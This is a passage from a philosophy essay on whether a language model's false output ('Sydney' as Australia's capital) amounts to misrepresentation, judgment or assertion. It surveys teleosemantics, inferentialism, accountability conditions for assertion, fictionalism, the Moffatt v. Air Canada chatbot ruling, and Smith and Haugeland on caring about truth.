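Millikan's theory can easily accommodate the nervous animal, because she doesn't require signs to be reliable. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why the kind still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, though very few ever do. Millikan applies the definition to learned behaviours, customs, words and artefacts as well as organs.

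She also distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer. David Papineau, a philosopher who defends a similar view, illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that respond to one alarm call by running into the trees, to another by looking up and to a third by looking down. The monkeys that hear a call are its consumers, and the call is true when their response would help them survive. Running into the trees helps when there is a leopard, so a leopard call set off by a falling branch is false, however often branches set off such calls.

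Millikan can also use this reasoning to answer the question about the bacteria. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped earlier bacteria only when there was less oxygen in that direction. In *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, DeLancey therefore says the magnets' content is "away from oxygen" rather than "towards north". On this reading, the bar magnet produces a false state. This depends on biologists having the history right, though. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* describes a newly discovered species that swims opposite to the way researchers expected, which raised doubts about what the navigation accomplishes.

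Even the correct history may not settle what a state means. Earlier frogs survived by snapping at things that were at once flies, small dark moving objects and food. When an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past a frog, the frog's state is true if it means "small dark moving object" and false if it means "food". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this indeterminacy as a leading reason people think the whole project might fail. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a different problem. It could turn out that objects have no colours and that our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. Theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this, because they hold that what a state tracks determines its content.

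### Falsity without a sense of obligation

Some philosophers think these theories leave out what is special about judgment, which is that people ought to judge truly. Facts about past selection don't create obligations. Papineau accepts this in his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney, 1999). He remarks that even if evolution designed his knuckles for hitting people, it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone.

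Papineau replies that judgment doesn't need norms of its own. He treats truth as a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. Someone who wants a fast car ought to tune the engine, and someone who wants true beliefs ought to look at the evidence. The "ought" comes from valuing truth, for personal or moral reasons. Papineau describes an elderly man who avoids learning his real chance of developing cancer because the knowledge would upset him. If the man can do nothing about it, Papineau doesn't think he violates any requirement, yet his hopeful belief may still be false.

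This view fits young children and animals, who seem to have beliefs but don't try to follow rules for reaching the truth. (Papineau uses "judgement" for beliefs and the statements that express them.) Trying to have true beliefs requires a notion of true belief, which on his view comes later than believing and which even adults often don't bother to use. His argument works only if we can explain what beliefs are about without mentioning norms. If we can, a language model wouldn't need any sense of obligation to the truth to be in a false state.

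Tyler Burge reaches a similar conclusion about error by studying perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he draws on vision science, which explains how animals keep track of sizes, shapes and distances while the pattern of light on their eyes changes. A man ten metres away casts an image on the eye about half as tall as he would at five metres, but doesn't look half as tall. Burge treats such constancies as the mark of perception. An animal that sees its prey as closer than it is has an inaccurate perception, even if it has no concept of accuracy and never corrects itself. Burge doesn't derive this standard from biological usefulness, because an inaccurate state can be very useful. He would not count the bacterium as perceiving anything, since it has no comparable way of separating features of the world from changes in what reaches its magnets.

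### What "Sydney" could misrepresent after pretraining

If learning can give states their functions, the functions of a model's states depend on what its training preserved. Pretraining preserves whatever raises the probability the model assigns to the next token in the training text, even where that text is wrong about Australia. If a state's function is only to track likely text, it fails when the text continues with a different word from the one the model predicted, regardless of the facts about Australia.

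During a conversation, there is no existing text for the model to match. "Sydney" could then misrepresent, at most, how texts of that kind usually continue, and the sentence about Australia would be false only by the user's standard.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that next-token prediction is a language model's immediate function, but argue that it can also produce states with further functions that concern the world. The model has no direct contact with Australia, but its training text comes from people who have contact with the world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are likewise connected to uranium only through other people. Since causal links are common, Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that training selected a state because it carried information about something outside the text, and that the model uses the state for that reason.

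Their argument from pretraining rests on efficiency. If there are 200 countries and 500 ways of asking for a capital, a network that memorised every question with its answer would have to store 100,000 combinations. One that stored the capitals and the forms of question separately would need only 700 items. Since people have many more ways of describing the world than there are facts to describe, training puts pressure on a network to keep track of the facts. If a network does keep track of capitals, a state that links Australia to Sydney as its capital is wrong about Australia.

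Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Othello-GPT as evidence that this happens in at least one network. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, but its inner states came to encode whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When experimenters changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. On their account, the altered state misrepresented the game whether or not anything in the network detected the mismatch.

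Extending the argument from Othello to the capital of Australia is a large step, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while the words of a question don't determine which city is the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games have unusually strict rules, and claim only that pretraining can produce such functions in limited domains.

### What post-training adds

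They have more confidence in post-training, because developers can use it to reward answers for being correct. Their example is a method called direct preference optimisation, in which judges compare pairs of answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the ones they prefer. For each pair, it reduces the quantity

−log σ(β[log(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))]),

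where P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability that it gave before this training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Suppose that the judges prefer "Canberra", which starts at 0.55, to "Sydney", which starts at 0.40. Before any adjustment the penalty is 0.69. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.80 and 0.15, the penalty falls to about 0.63 with β set at 0.1.

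Suppose also that the judges rank answers only by how much truth they contain. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training then selects inner states because they help the model match the facts. If a state whose function is to track the capital of Australia represents it as Sydney, the state misrepresents the world and is false, even though the same model is usually right. A few hallucinations (confident false outputs) don't count against this account, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

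But nothing in the formula refers to Australia. Facts about Australia affect training only through the judges' choices, which depend on what the judges believe or manage to look up. This raises the same problem as the bacteria, because we can say either that training selected states for tracking the truth or that it selected them for tracking what the judges would accept. The two descriptions will nearly always agree about Australia's capital, and "Sydney" is an error on both. But if all the judges share a misconception, a model that repeats it makes an error on the first description and not on the second. Mendelovici's worry about errors that occur every time applies directly to this case.

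Dretske's point about learning somewhat reduces this indeterminacy. If a model can use its information about Australia in answers that no judge has seen, and can combine it with new evidence, it is less natural to say that the state tracks approval. Judges with different mistaken beliefs would also reward different errors, while their correct choices would have the facts in common. Neither consideration removes the indeterminacy completely. Coelho Mollo and Millière would not expect it to, because they consider the traditional demand for perfectly determinate content misguided in a scientific theory.

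The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning should determine whether a system's states are about anything, when pretraining accounts for most of what is impressive about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content.

Their view has a stranger consequence for what they call a Swamp LLM, an untrained network whose randomly assigned weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. Given the same random draws, both networks would output "Sydney" in the same conversations. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the trained model's states could be false but the duplicate's could not, because the duplicate has no history to give its states a function. If they are right, no test of outputs alone can establish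 that a state misrepresents, since the duplicate would pass every test the trained model passed.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had intentions of the right kind.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

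It follows that the output "Sydney" has no literal meaning and so is neither true nor false.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman called Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that Sita's statement was false. If so, her intention helped determine its meaning, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

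Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point beyond ambiguous words. The word "boot" can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada, so a speaker's intention has to settle which variety of English she is using. More generally, any string of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The speaker need not think about any of this, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. These consist in how a speaker's concepts explain what she says.

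This makes the second premise a claim about how models work, and they give several reasons for it. The software that divides text into tokens does so by frequency, not meaning. It assigns the same number to "bat" whether the text is about animals or cricket. Training then adjusts the model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about tokens. Finally, a model picks its words partly at random, and the options can contradict one another. By contrast, when Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief about the subway.

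The point about "bat" is the weakest of these. The shared number is only the network's input. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how training encourages vectors that vary with context. A human reader also starts from the same three letters in both cases. The argument from token prediction is stronger, but it assumes that predicting tokens is the only function training can give a model's states, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny.

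Externalists dispute the first premise. They hold that facts outside a speaker's mind determine what her words refer to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine a student, Lucy, who first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him. Her use of the name refers to Peano because the community she learned it from uses it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models acquire names from people's writing in the same way.

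Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require this kind of lightweight intention, but see no clear argument that models have it or that they lack it.

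Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold the more radical view that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model uses one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of men share. If a famous boxer is the main source, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They also object that many effects do not represent their causes. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, which is why they also require a history of selection, so this objection does not refute their argument.

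Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain how people learn anything from meaningless strings. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to have the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail as English by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge by treating a model's outputs this way. On their view, the user who reads "Sydney" supplies the claim about Australia and then finds that it is false, so the error is again an outside-standard error.

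Leighton (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that whether a model's words represent the world depends on what a theory of meaning requires, such as intentions, causal links or proper functions. But a theory of what words require doesn't automatically apply to inner states. A bacterium has no communicative intentions, yet on Millikan's account its magnets can misrepresent the water. Someone could therefore accept that a model's outputs are meaningless and still hold that one of its inner states is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would resist this too, because they deny that a model's vectors carry information about objects in the world. Their premise about intentions isn't enough to support that denial, so they also need their claims about how models work.

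### From a false state to a false judgment

Even in people, a state can be false without any false judgment. In a Kanizsa figure, notched discs make viewers see the edges of a triangle that has not been drawn. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex can respond as if the edges were there, which on their account is misrepresentation. A viewer who knows the illusion can have this false state in her visual system without judging that there are any edges.

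A model could likewise contain a false state without making a false judgment. Its states can also contribute to an output without the model putting anything forward as true. If a user asks for a plausible wrong answer to a quiz question about Australia's capital, a model might output "Sydney" partly because an inner state correctly links Australia to Canberra. In another conversation, a state that links Australia to Sydney might help it complete the sentence "Many people wrongly believe that the capital is". In Frege's terms, both cases involve a content but no acknowledgement of its truth.

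Dretske would require little beyond misrepresentation. A state that represents Sydney as Australia's capital is at least a proto-belief if it guides behaviour because of what it represents. A model might use such a state to answer when asked for the capital, to name the city where parliament meets and to object when someone says "Canberra". This would make it harder to say that the model merely contains the content. Frege's account of judgment also requires an act. A model's training history may explain why a state is about Australia, but it cannot show that such an act took place in a given conversation.

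## Assertion as something a speaker answers for

Some philosophers explain the act that Frege described by how speakers deal with one another, and at first set inner states aside. Suppose a travel agent tells a customer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. He may rely on her word, ask how she knows, and blame her if he then books a flight to the wrong city. On this approach, the agent has made a claim because she now has to answer for what she said, whereas a thermostat doesn't have to answer for its reading.

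### What a report needs besides reliability

The approach goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars asks when someone who looks at a green tie and says "This is green" expresses knowledge. Her words must reliably indicate that something green is in front of her, but a response produced by training alone could be just as reliable. Sellars also requires her to know that her words are reliable in such conditions, so that she could offer this as a reason for believing them. He holds that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

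In an example from Sellars, a tie seller named John calls a tie green under his shop's new electric lighting, then finds that it is blue in daylight. He learns to say, indoors, that the tie "looks green". Sellars explains that "looks green" has the same content as "is green", but without the speaker's endorsement. In Frege's notation, it would keep the horizontal stroke, which marks the content, and omit the vertical stroke, which marks the judgment that the content is true.

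The requirement that the speaker know her own reliability seems to lead to a regress. She could learn only from past cases that her colour reports are reliable, and she could use those cases only if she already knew what colours things had been. Sellars replies that her early responses need not have been knowledge when she made them. Once she has mastered the practice, she can look back on them as evidence that her reports are reliable.

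Sellars put this condition on knowledge, so a speaker who fails it might still say something false. Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, holds that a speaker must have a place in the practice of giving reasons to claim anything. He gives the example of a parrot that makes the sound "red" in front of red things as dependably as a person does. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he argues that the person differs from the parrot because she can use her report in reasoning. She treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as a reason to say "That's coloured", and as ruling out "That's green". The parrot does none of this, so Brandom denies that its noise means that the thing is red.

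Unlike the parrot, a language model that works only with text has never responded to a red thing, but its outputs usually respect the inferences that the parrot ignores. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) therefore propose Brandom's theory, which explains the meaning of words by their role in inference, as the right account of what a model's words mean. They favor it partly because it doesn't require them to decide whether models have intentions. But inferences matter to Brandom because they change what a speaker has to answer for, and skill in producing them may not be enough to make a model answerable for what it says.

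### What "Sydney is the capital" commits a speaker to

A commitment, in Brandom's sense, is a responsibility that a speaker takes on by making a claim. She has to accept what follows from the claim and give reasons for it if someone properly challenges her. An entitlement is the right to make the claim, which she has if she can meet such challenges. A speaker who guesses is committed to her guess without being entitled to it. Scorekeeping is each participant's unwritten running account of what everyone is committed and entitled to. It affects which remarks people let pass and which they question.

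The travel agent's claim that Sydney is the capital commits her to more than she said. If she accepts that the federal parliament meets in the capital, she is also committed to the claim that it meets in Sydney. Her claim also excludes "Canberra is the capital". Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People sometimes commit themselves to two incompatible claims, and then they are entitled to neither until they give something up.

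The agent also licenses her customer to repeat her claim. He can tell his family that Sydney is the capital and refer them to her if they question it. Brandom lets many claims stand until someone challenges them, so she needn't prove everything in advance. But when the customer asks "Are you sure?", she owes him evidence, such as a page in an atlas.

If the customer already knows that the capital is Canberra, he attributes to the agent a commitment that he doesn't share. For Brandom, if he called her claim true, he would be taking on the same commitment himself, and if he said that she knew it, he would also be crediting her with entitlement to it. This explains what it is to treat a claim as false without mentioning any state in the speaker's head. Brandom denies that a claim is correct whenever everybody accepts it. He argues that every scorekeeper already distinguishes how things are from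 how anyone, including herself, takes them to be.

To withdraw her claim, the agent has to stop using it as a premise and drop whatever she accepted only because of it, including the idea that parliament meets in Sydney. Anyone who repeated the claim on her word also loses his entitlement to it, so a conscientious agent would warn him. She needn't say that Sydney is not the capital, because she may have found only that she has no reason to think it is. If she also says that she was wrong, she acknowledges an error and takes on a new commitment that conflicts with the old one.

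In the conversation about Australia, the model's second output is worded like this stronger withdrawal. A user can check whether the model has also dropped what depended on the withdrawn claim by asking where she can watch parliament. If the output names a building in Sydney, the withdrawal changed one sentence but not what depended on it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, judge that advanced chatbots are impressive, though far from perfect, at defending what they put forward, avoiding contradictions and retracting claims that turn out to lack support.

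A chatbot can also produce the wording of an apology when there is nothing to withdraw. *Chatbot Apologies: Beyond Bullshit* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation in which the user began by telling Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost $130. Copilot apologised, asked what the topic had been and promised to help put things right. The user hadn't said what the answer was, so the apology could not have withdrawn any particular claim. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies.

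### Whether anyone can hold a model to a claim

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies Brandom's terms to language models and concludes that only the human participants keep score. People decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it, while the model undertakes no commitments. Fenoglio says this would be true however capable models became, because being committed means occupying a position among others who can challenge and sanction one another. In his view, no behaviour of an isolated system could show that it occupies such a position.

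Brandom says that commitments are "creatures of the practical attitudes of the members of a linguistic community" (quoted by the computational linguist Schlangen in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, 2025). On this account, a community creates commitments by how it treats speakers, but one-sided treatment can't be enough. Whoever is assessed must also be able to acknowledge the commitment and assess others in return. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and the trials did not make the pigs parties to the law. People therefore don't give a model commitments merely by challenging its claims and holding it to its earlier answers.

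A model can output an assessment of what a user has said. Fenoglio would answer that this is only more behaviour. But if no behaviour counts, his criterion doesn't help much in deciding whether a model could ever qualify. He also leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems the required position. His argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that a model's skill with reasons doesn't by itself make the model answerable for them.

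Arai and Tsugawa look for norms in post-training. Developers often use human raters' comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r, by reducing

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

with the same σ as in direct preference optimisation. If "Canberra" scores 1.2 and "Sydney" scores 0.4, the penalty is about 0.37. Adding 5 to both scores leaves it unchanged, because only the difference matters. The procedure ranks one answer above the other, which is less than Brandom requires. On his account, a person who claims that Canberra is the capital loses the right to say that Sydney is. A lower score makes "Sydney" less attractive and does not exclude it.

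Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for models. On a simple version of such a theory, if everyone whose opinion counted believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, the output "Sydney" would be true. Brandom tries to avoid this result, which would leave no room for a mistake that everyone shares. Poibeau also draws on Brandom in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* (2026), but points out that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions. Even if the model's word "Sydney" refers to Sydney, someone still has to be accountable for the claim about the city.

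### Butlin and Viebahn's two conditions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system is capable of assertion only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can hold it accountable by sanctioning it. They derive the second condition from the view that assertion is a social practice with norms.

Pretrained models fail the first condition because, as Williams and Bayne explain the argument, their outputs may have no function beyond being statistically probable. If developers fine-tune a model for correctness or for groundedness (agreement with supplied sources), its outputs may acquire the function of being true or informative, for reasons like those Coelho Mollo and Millière give about inner states.

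Butlin and Viebahn think that these fine-tuned models still fail the second condition. Williams and Bayne set out the three things that a sanction involves on this account:

1. The people who talk to the system keep track of how credible it is.
2. The system is sensitive to their keeping track.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the system.

Users keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and post-training lets human assessments shape a model's dispositions, so some models may meet the first two parts. To show why the third is necessary, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two parts, but it has no interests, so it seems absurd to say that it makes assertions or that anyone has punished it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably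 have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots do.

### Retraining, lost trust and correction

Retraining a model after complaints about "Sydney" looks like recalibrating the thermometer on a larger scale. The new weights may produce better answers without anything bad having happened to the old ones. Schlangen allows that there is some accountability when users abandon a named chatbot or its developer retrains it, but "only in aggregate". The user who received the answer "Sydney" has no way to sanction the speaker of that sentence. If she stops trusting the product, the company may lose money, which counts as a sanction on the company.

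Correction within a conversation is closer to what happens between people. The user can point out the mistake and refuse to accept later answers without a source, and the model's outputs may then become more careful. These changes satisfy the second part of the condition. Whether they satisfy the third depends on whether the model has anything at stake in keeping the user's trust.

Some people make assertions without caring whether they lose credibility. A dying man who names his killer won't live to suffer from a bad reputation, yet courts have long treated such statements as evidence. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that their condition concerns what a speaker is capable of. The dying man still has interests, since things can go well or badly for him, even if nobody will be able to punish him for lying. But this reply makes it less clear why interests matter to assertion, since they need not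 affect what he says or what his listeners do with it.

The thermometer example can't show whether assertion requires interests, because a thermometer lacks much else as well. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't defend or explain a reading, or switch from stating facts to telling a story. They predict that we would be less reluctant to call it an asserter if an engineer added these abilities. A better test would be a case that lacks only interests. A fine-tuned language model may be close to such a case, but whether it makes assertions is the very question in dispute, so an appeal to intuition about it would prove little.

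Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo, although she doesn't yet fully understand words or other people's minds. They place chatbots in this category too, with a different mix of abilities. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel had objected in 2022 that asserting and promising don't come in degrees. Both sides may be partly right, because someone can gradually acquire the abilities needed for promising even though each promise either binds her or doesn't. If so, showing that a model has some of the relevant abilities wouldn't settle whether its output "Sydney" committed it to anything.

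### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same negative conclusion as Butlin and Viebahn by a different route. He is answering philosophers who say that a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker gives passengers knowledge in the same way as an employee's. His argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
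2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So present language models cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. It doesn't require admiration. Almotahari borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's example of a boxer who respects an opponent's left hook, which would be dangerous to ignore. A cooperative speaker likewise lets the listener's need for information restrict what she says, and tries to get things right for him.

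Almotahari supports the second premise with a point about fairness. If two people share a project and one gives weight to the other's aims, the other benefits and ought to do the same in return. He calls a partner who doesn't a moocher. So if a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect. Almotahari holds that users owe models no such respect, and concludes that models have none for users. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, agree that chatbots lack the capacities that respect between persons requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière have also argued that a model's inner states can be false, so Coelho Mollo evidently doesn't think that misrepresenting the world requires those capacities.

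The weak point is the claim that users owe models nothing. Someone who is unsure whether a model takes her aims into account in the relevant sense is just as unsure whether she owes it anything for doing so. She could accept the principle of fairness and suspend judgment on both. The fifth premise is also open to doubt, because a hostile witness asserts things under cross-examination without caring what the lawyer wants to know. Almotahari regards such speech as parasitic on cooperation, and the witness can presumably cooperate with other people. But he also says that using "assertion" to mean a direct way of passing on knowledge is partly a choice of terminology. A philosopher who uses the word for any claim that the speaker must defend could accept much of his account and still count some outputs as assertions.

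### Make-believe

If the model asserts nothing, we need to explain what the user is doing when she asks it about Australia and accepts the reply. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, says the user is playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who makes assertions. On this view, the chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, but within the game they mean what the same words would mean if a person said them.

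People can learn facts from such games. Someone who says that the Italian town of Crotone is on the arch of the boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks that a person who asks Apple's assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can likewise learn it from the answer "Ouagadougou". This resembles Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz meaning, but Mallory adds an account of the user's attitude, on which users can treat the output as speech without believing that a person is speaking.

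On Mallory's view, "Sydney" is a false assertion only within the game, but a user who believes it makes a real mistake, like a traveller who trusts a bad map. Williams and Bayne object that he sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator as speakers, and treats the chatbot as merely a better prop. A fictionalist can partly accommodate this objection, because a prop may be very complicated inside. Mallory separates what a network's text means from whether the network contains representations, just as a parrot's brain may represent things even though its words mean nothing.

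### Asserting through a machine

Another view attributes the assertion to humans rather than to the model. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. In an example that Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. She speaks the words, but he makes the request through her. A company could similarly make assertions using a chatbot as its proxy.

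A Canadian case shows how a tribunal can assign responsibility in this way. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. Its chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The chatbot's message linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused him the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him.

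In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

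The decision says who had to pay, and a misprinted price list might have led to the same result. It doesn't follow that Air Canada made an assertion, still less that anyone there judged that Moffatt could claim the fare later, since the airline's own policy was the opposite. Moffatt's case therefore suggests that someone can have to answer for a false statement although nobody made the corresponding false judgment. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not clearly about a language model.)

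The proxy view is most plausible when an organisation uses a chatbot to act on its behalf, as Air Canada did. It is less plausible when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about Australia, because no person or company chose or endorsed the answer "Sydney". Williams and Bayne also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy simply reads out somebody else's words, only the other person asserts anything. If she is free to decide how to speak for somebody, she makes her own assertions about what that person thinks, and others can hold her responsible for them. A chatbot composes its sentences, so it is unlike the first kind of proxy, but treating it as the second kind brings back the question the view was meant to avoid, which is whether a chatbot can make assertions of its own.

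*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises the further difficulty that commitments in conversation attach to particular speakers. When the user asks "Are you sure?", she wants reasons from whatever just told her "Sydney". The developer may compensate her for a loss, but it has no reasons of its own to give her for that answer.

### Judging without asserting

Most of these arguments concern assertion, and it would take a further argument to show that a model that cannot assert also cannot judge. Frege called assertion the communication of a judgment, which suggests that the judgment comes first. A hermit who looks at the sky and concludes that it will rain has judged, although nobody hears him or tracks his credibility. Butlin and Viebahn base their sanction condition on the social character of assertion, so a model could fail it and still take something to be true.

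Other philosophers reverse Frege's order. Dummett described judgment as the internalised form of assertion. Sellars imagined a community that can talk about public things but has no concept of thoughts, until a genius called Jones explains people's intelligent behaviour by supposing that something like speech goes on inside them. On such views, the hermit can judge in silence because he first learned to make claims among other people. Schlangen goes further and says that every mental act, including recognising or believing something, comes with an implicit assertion that it meets a public standard. If so, a being that could never answer to others could not judge.

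Jones's story doesn't establish this, and Sellars did not intend it to show that thoughts began with Jones. People might need public speech to form the concept of a thought without needing it to think, much as patients had blood pressure before doctors learned about it from instruments. Glock's ape, which looks from one box to another before it chooses, may still judge without asserting anything. Using assertion to explain judgment is also difficult if, as Bernard Williams held, asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes, because a speaker must then be able to believe before she can assert.

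Some models reason in a trace that is hidden from users. If a trace moves from "Sydney" to a reason against it and then to "Canberra", no listener has relied on "Sydney" or could have sanctioned anyone for it, so it was not an assertion by Butlin and Viebahn's standard. A person working alone can still hold herself to her earlier claims, and Brandom's scorekeepers track their own commitments as well as other people's. The model would be doing something comparable only if it dropped "Sydney" because of the reason against it and stopped relying on whatever had depended on "Sydney".

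## Whether judgment requires caring about truth

Someone who gives up a belief when she has nobody to answer to usually does so because she wants to get things right. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith treated this kind of concern as essential to judgment. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that AI systems can calculate with enormous power and still judge nothing, because they don't care whether the world is as they represent it. If he is right, the output "Sydney" was not a judgment, and the correct answer, "Canberra", would not have been one either.

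### Reckoning and judgment

Smith calls what computers do "reckoning". A reckoning system works with representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but doesn't understand what they are about. In the passages Keer quotes in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), judgment requires enough understanding to hold one's own representations to account. Someone who judges knows the difference between appearance and reality. She also "defers" to the world by giving up her representation when the two don't match.

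Smith imagines a computer that is told to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. A person could miss the swap too, but Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick the user meant from whatever stick happens to be in the drive. If someone tells the user about the swap, she will understand that her file is on the wrong stick, whereas for the computer no particular stick was ever the right one.

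A similar question arises when a language model reads a web page that gives Sydney as Australia's capital and repeats this in its answer. Does the model have any way to distinguish Australia's capital from the city that this page calls the capital? A model that has learned about Canberra from thousands of other texts has more information than the computer with the stick, although all of it is still text.

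Smith owed much of this to the American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010), who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland used chess to explain the commitment he had in mind. A player who seems to see a rook move diagonally can't just note the fact and play on, because nothing that moves like that is a rook. She checks whether she misread the board or somebody knocked the piece. If such things keep happening whatever she checks, she has to stop treating the game as chess. Haugeland thought that scientists are committed to their theories in the same way. They insist that results fit the theory, look hard for mistakes when they don't, and may eventually have to abandon the theory. Unlike liability to sanction, this commitment doesn't depend on anyone else to enforce it.

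### Getting things right and being good

Smith's standard also has an ethical side. In the abstract for a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he describes judgment as thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Elsewhere he likens it to phronesis, the Greek term for practical wisdom, and says it is what we find missing when we say somebody lacks judgment. Keer admits she couldn't work out how this everyday sense fits with the more specific ideas about representation.

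A person can defer to the world without any real ethical commitment. A swindler who wants to empty a widow's bank account may take great care to find out how much is in it. If he believes she has £50,000 and then sees a statement showing £5,000, he drops the belief and changes his plan. He defers to the world as readily as an honest accountant would, and it would be very odd to say that he never judged how much money she had. If Smith reserves the word "judgment" for something nobler, his conclusion that computers lack judgment leaves open whether they can take something false to be true.

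Caring is harder to place on one side or the other. Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes Smith as saying that a system must be able to tell right from wrong and must also "care about the difference". Even the swindler cares whether he has the figure right, if only because he wants the money. Smith has a good reason to require caring, because if the difference between right and wrong doesn't matter to a system, any standard it falls short of seems to be ours, as with the thermostat.

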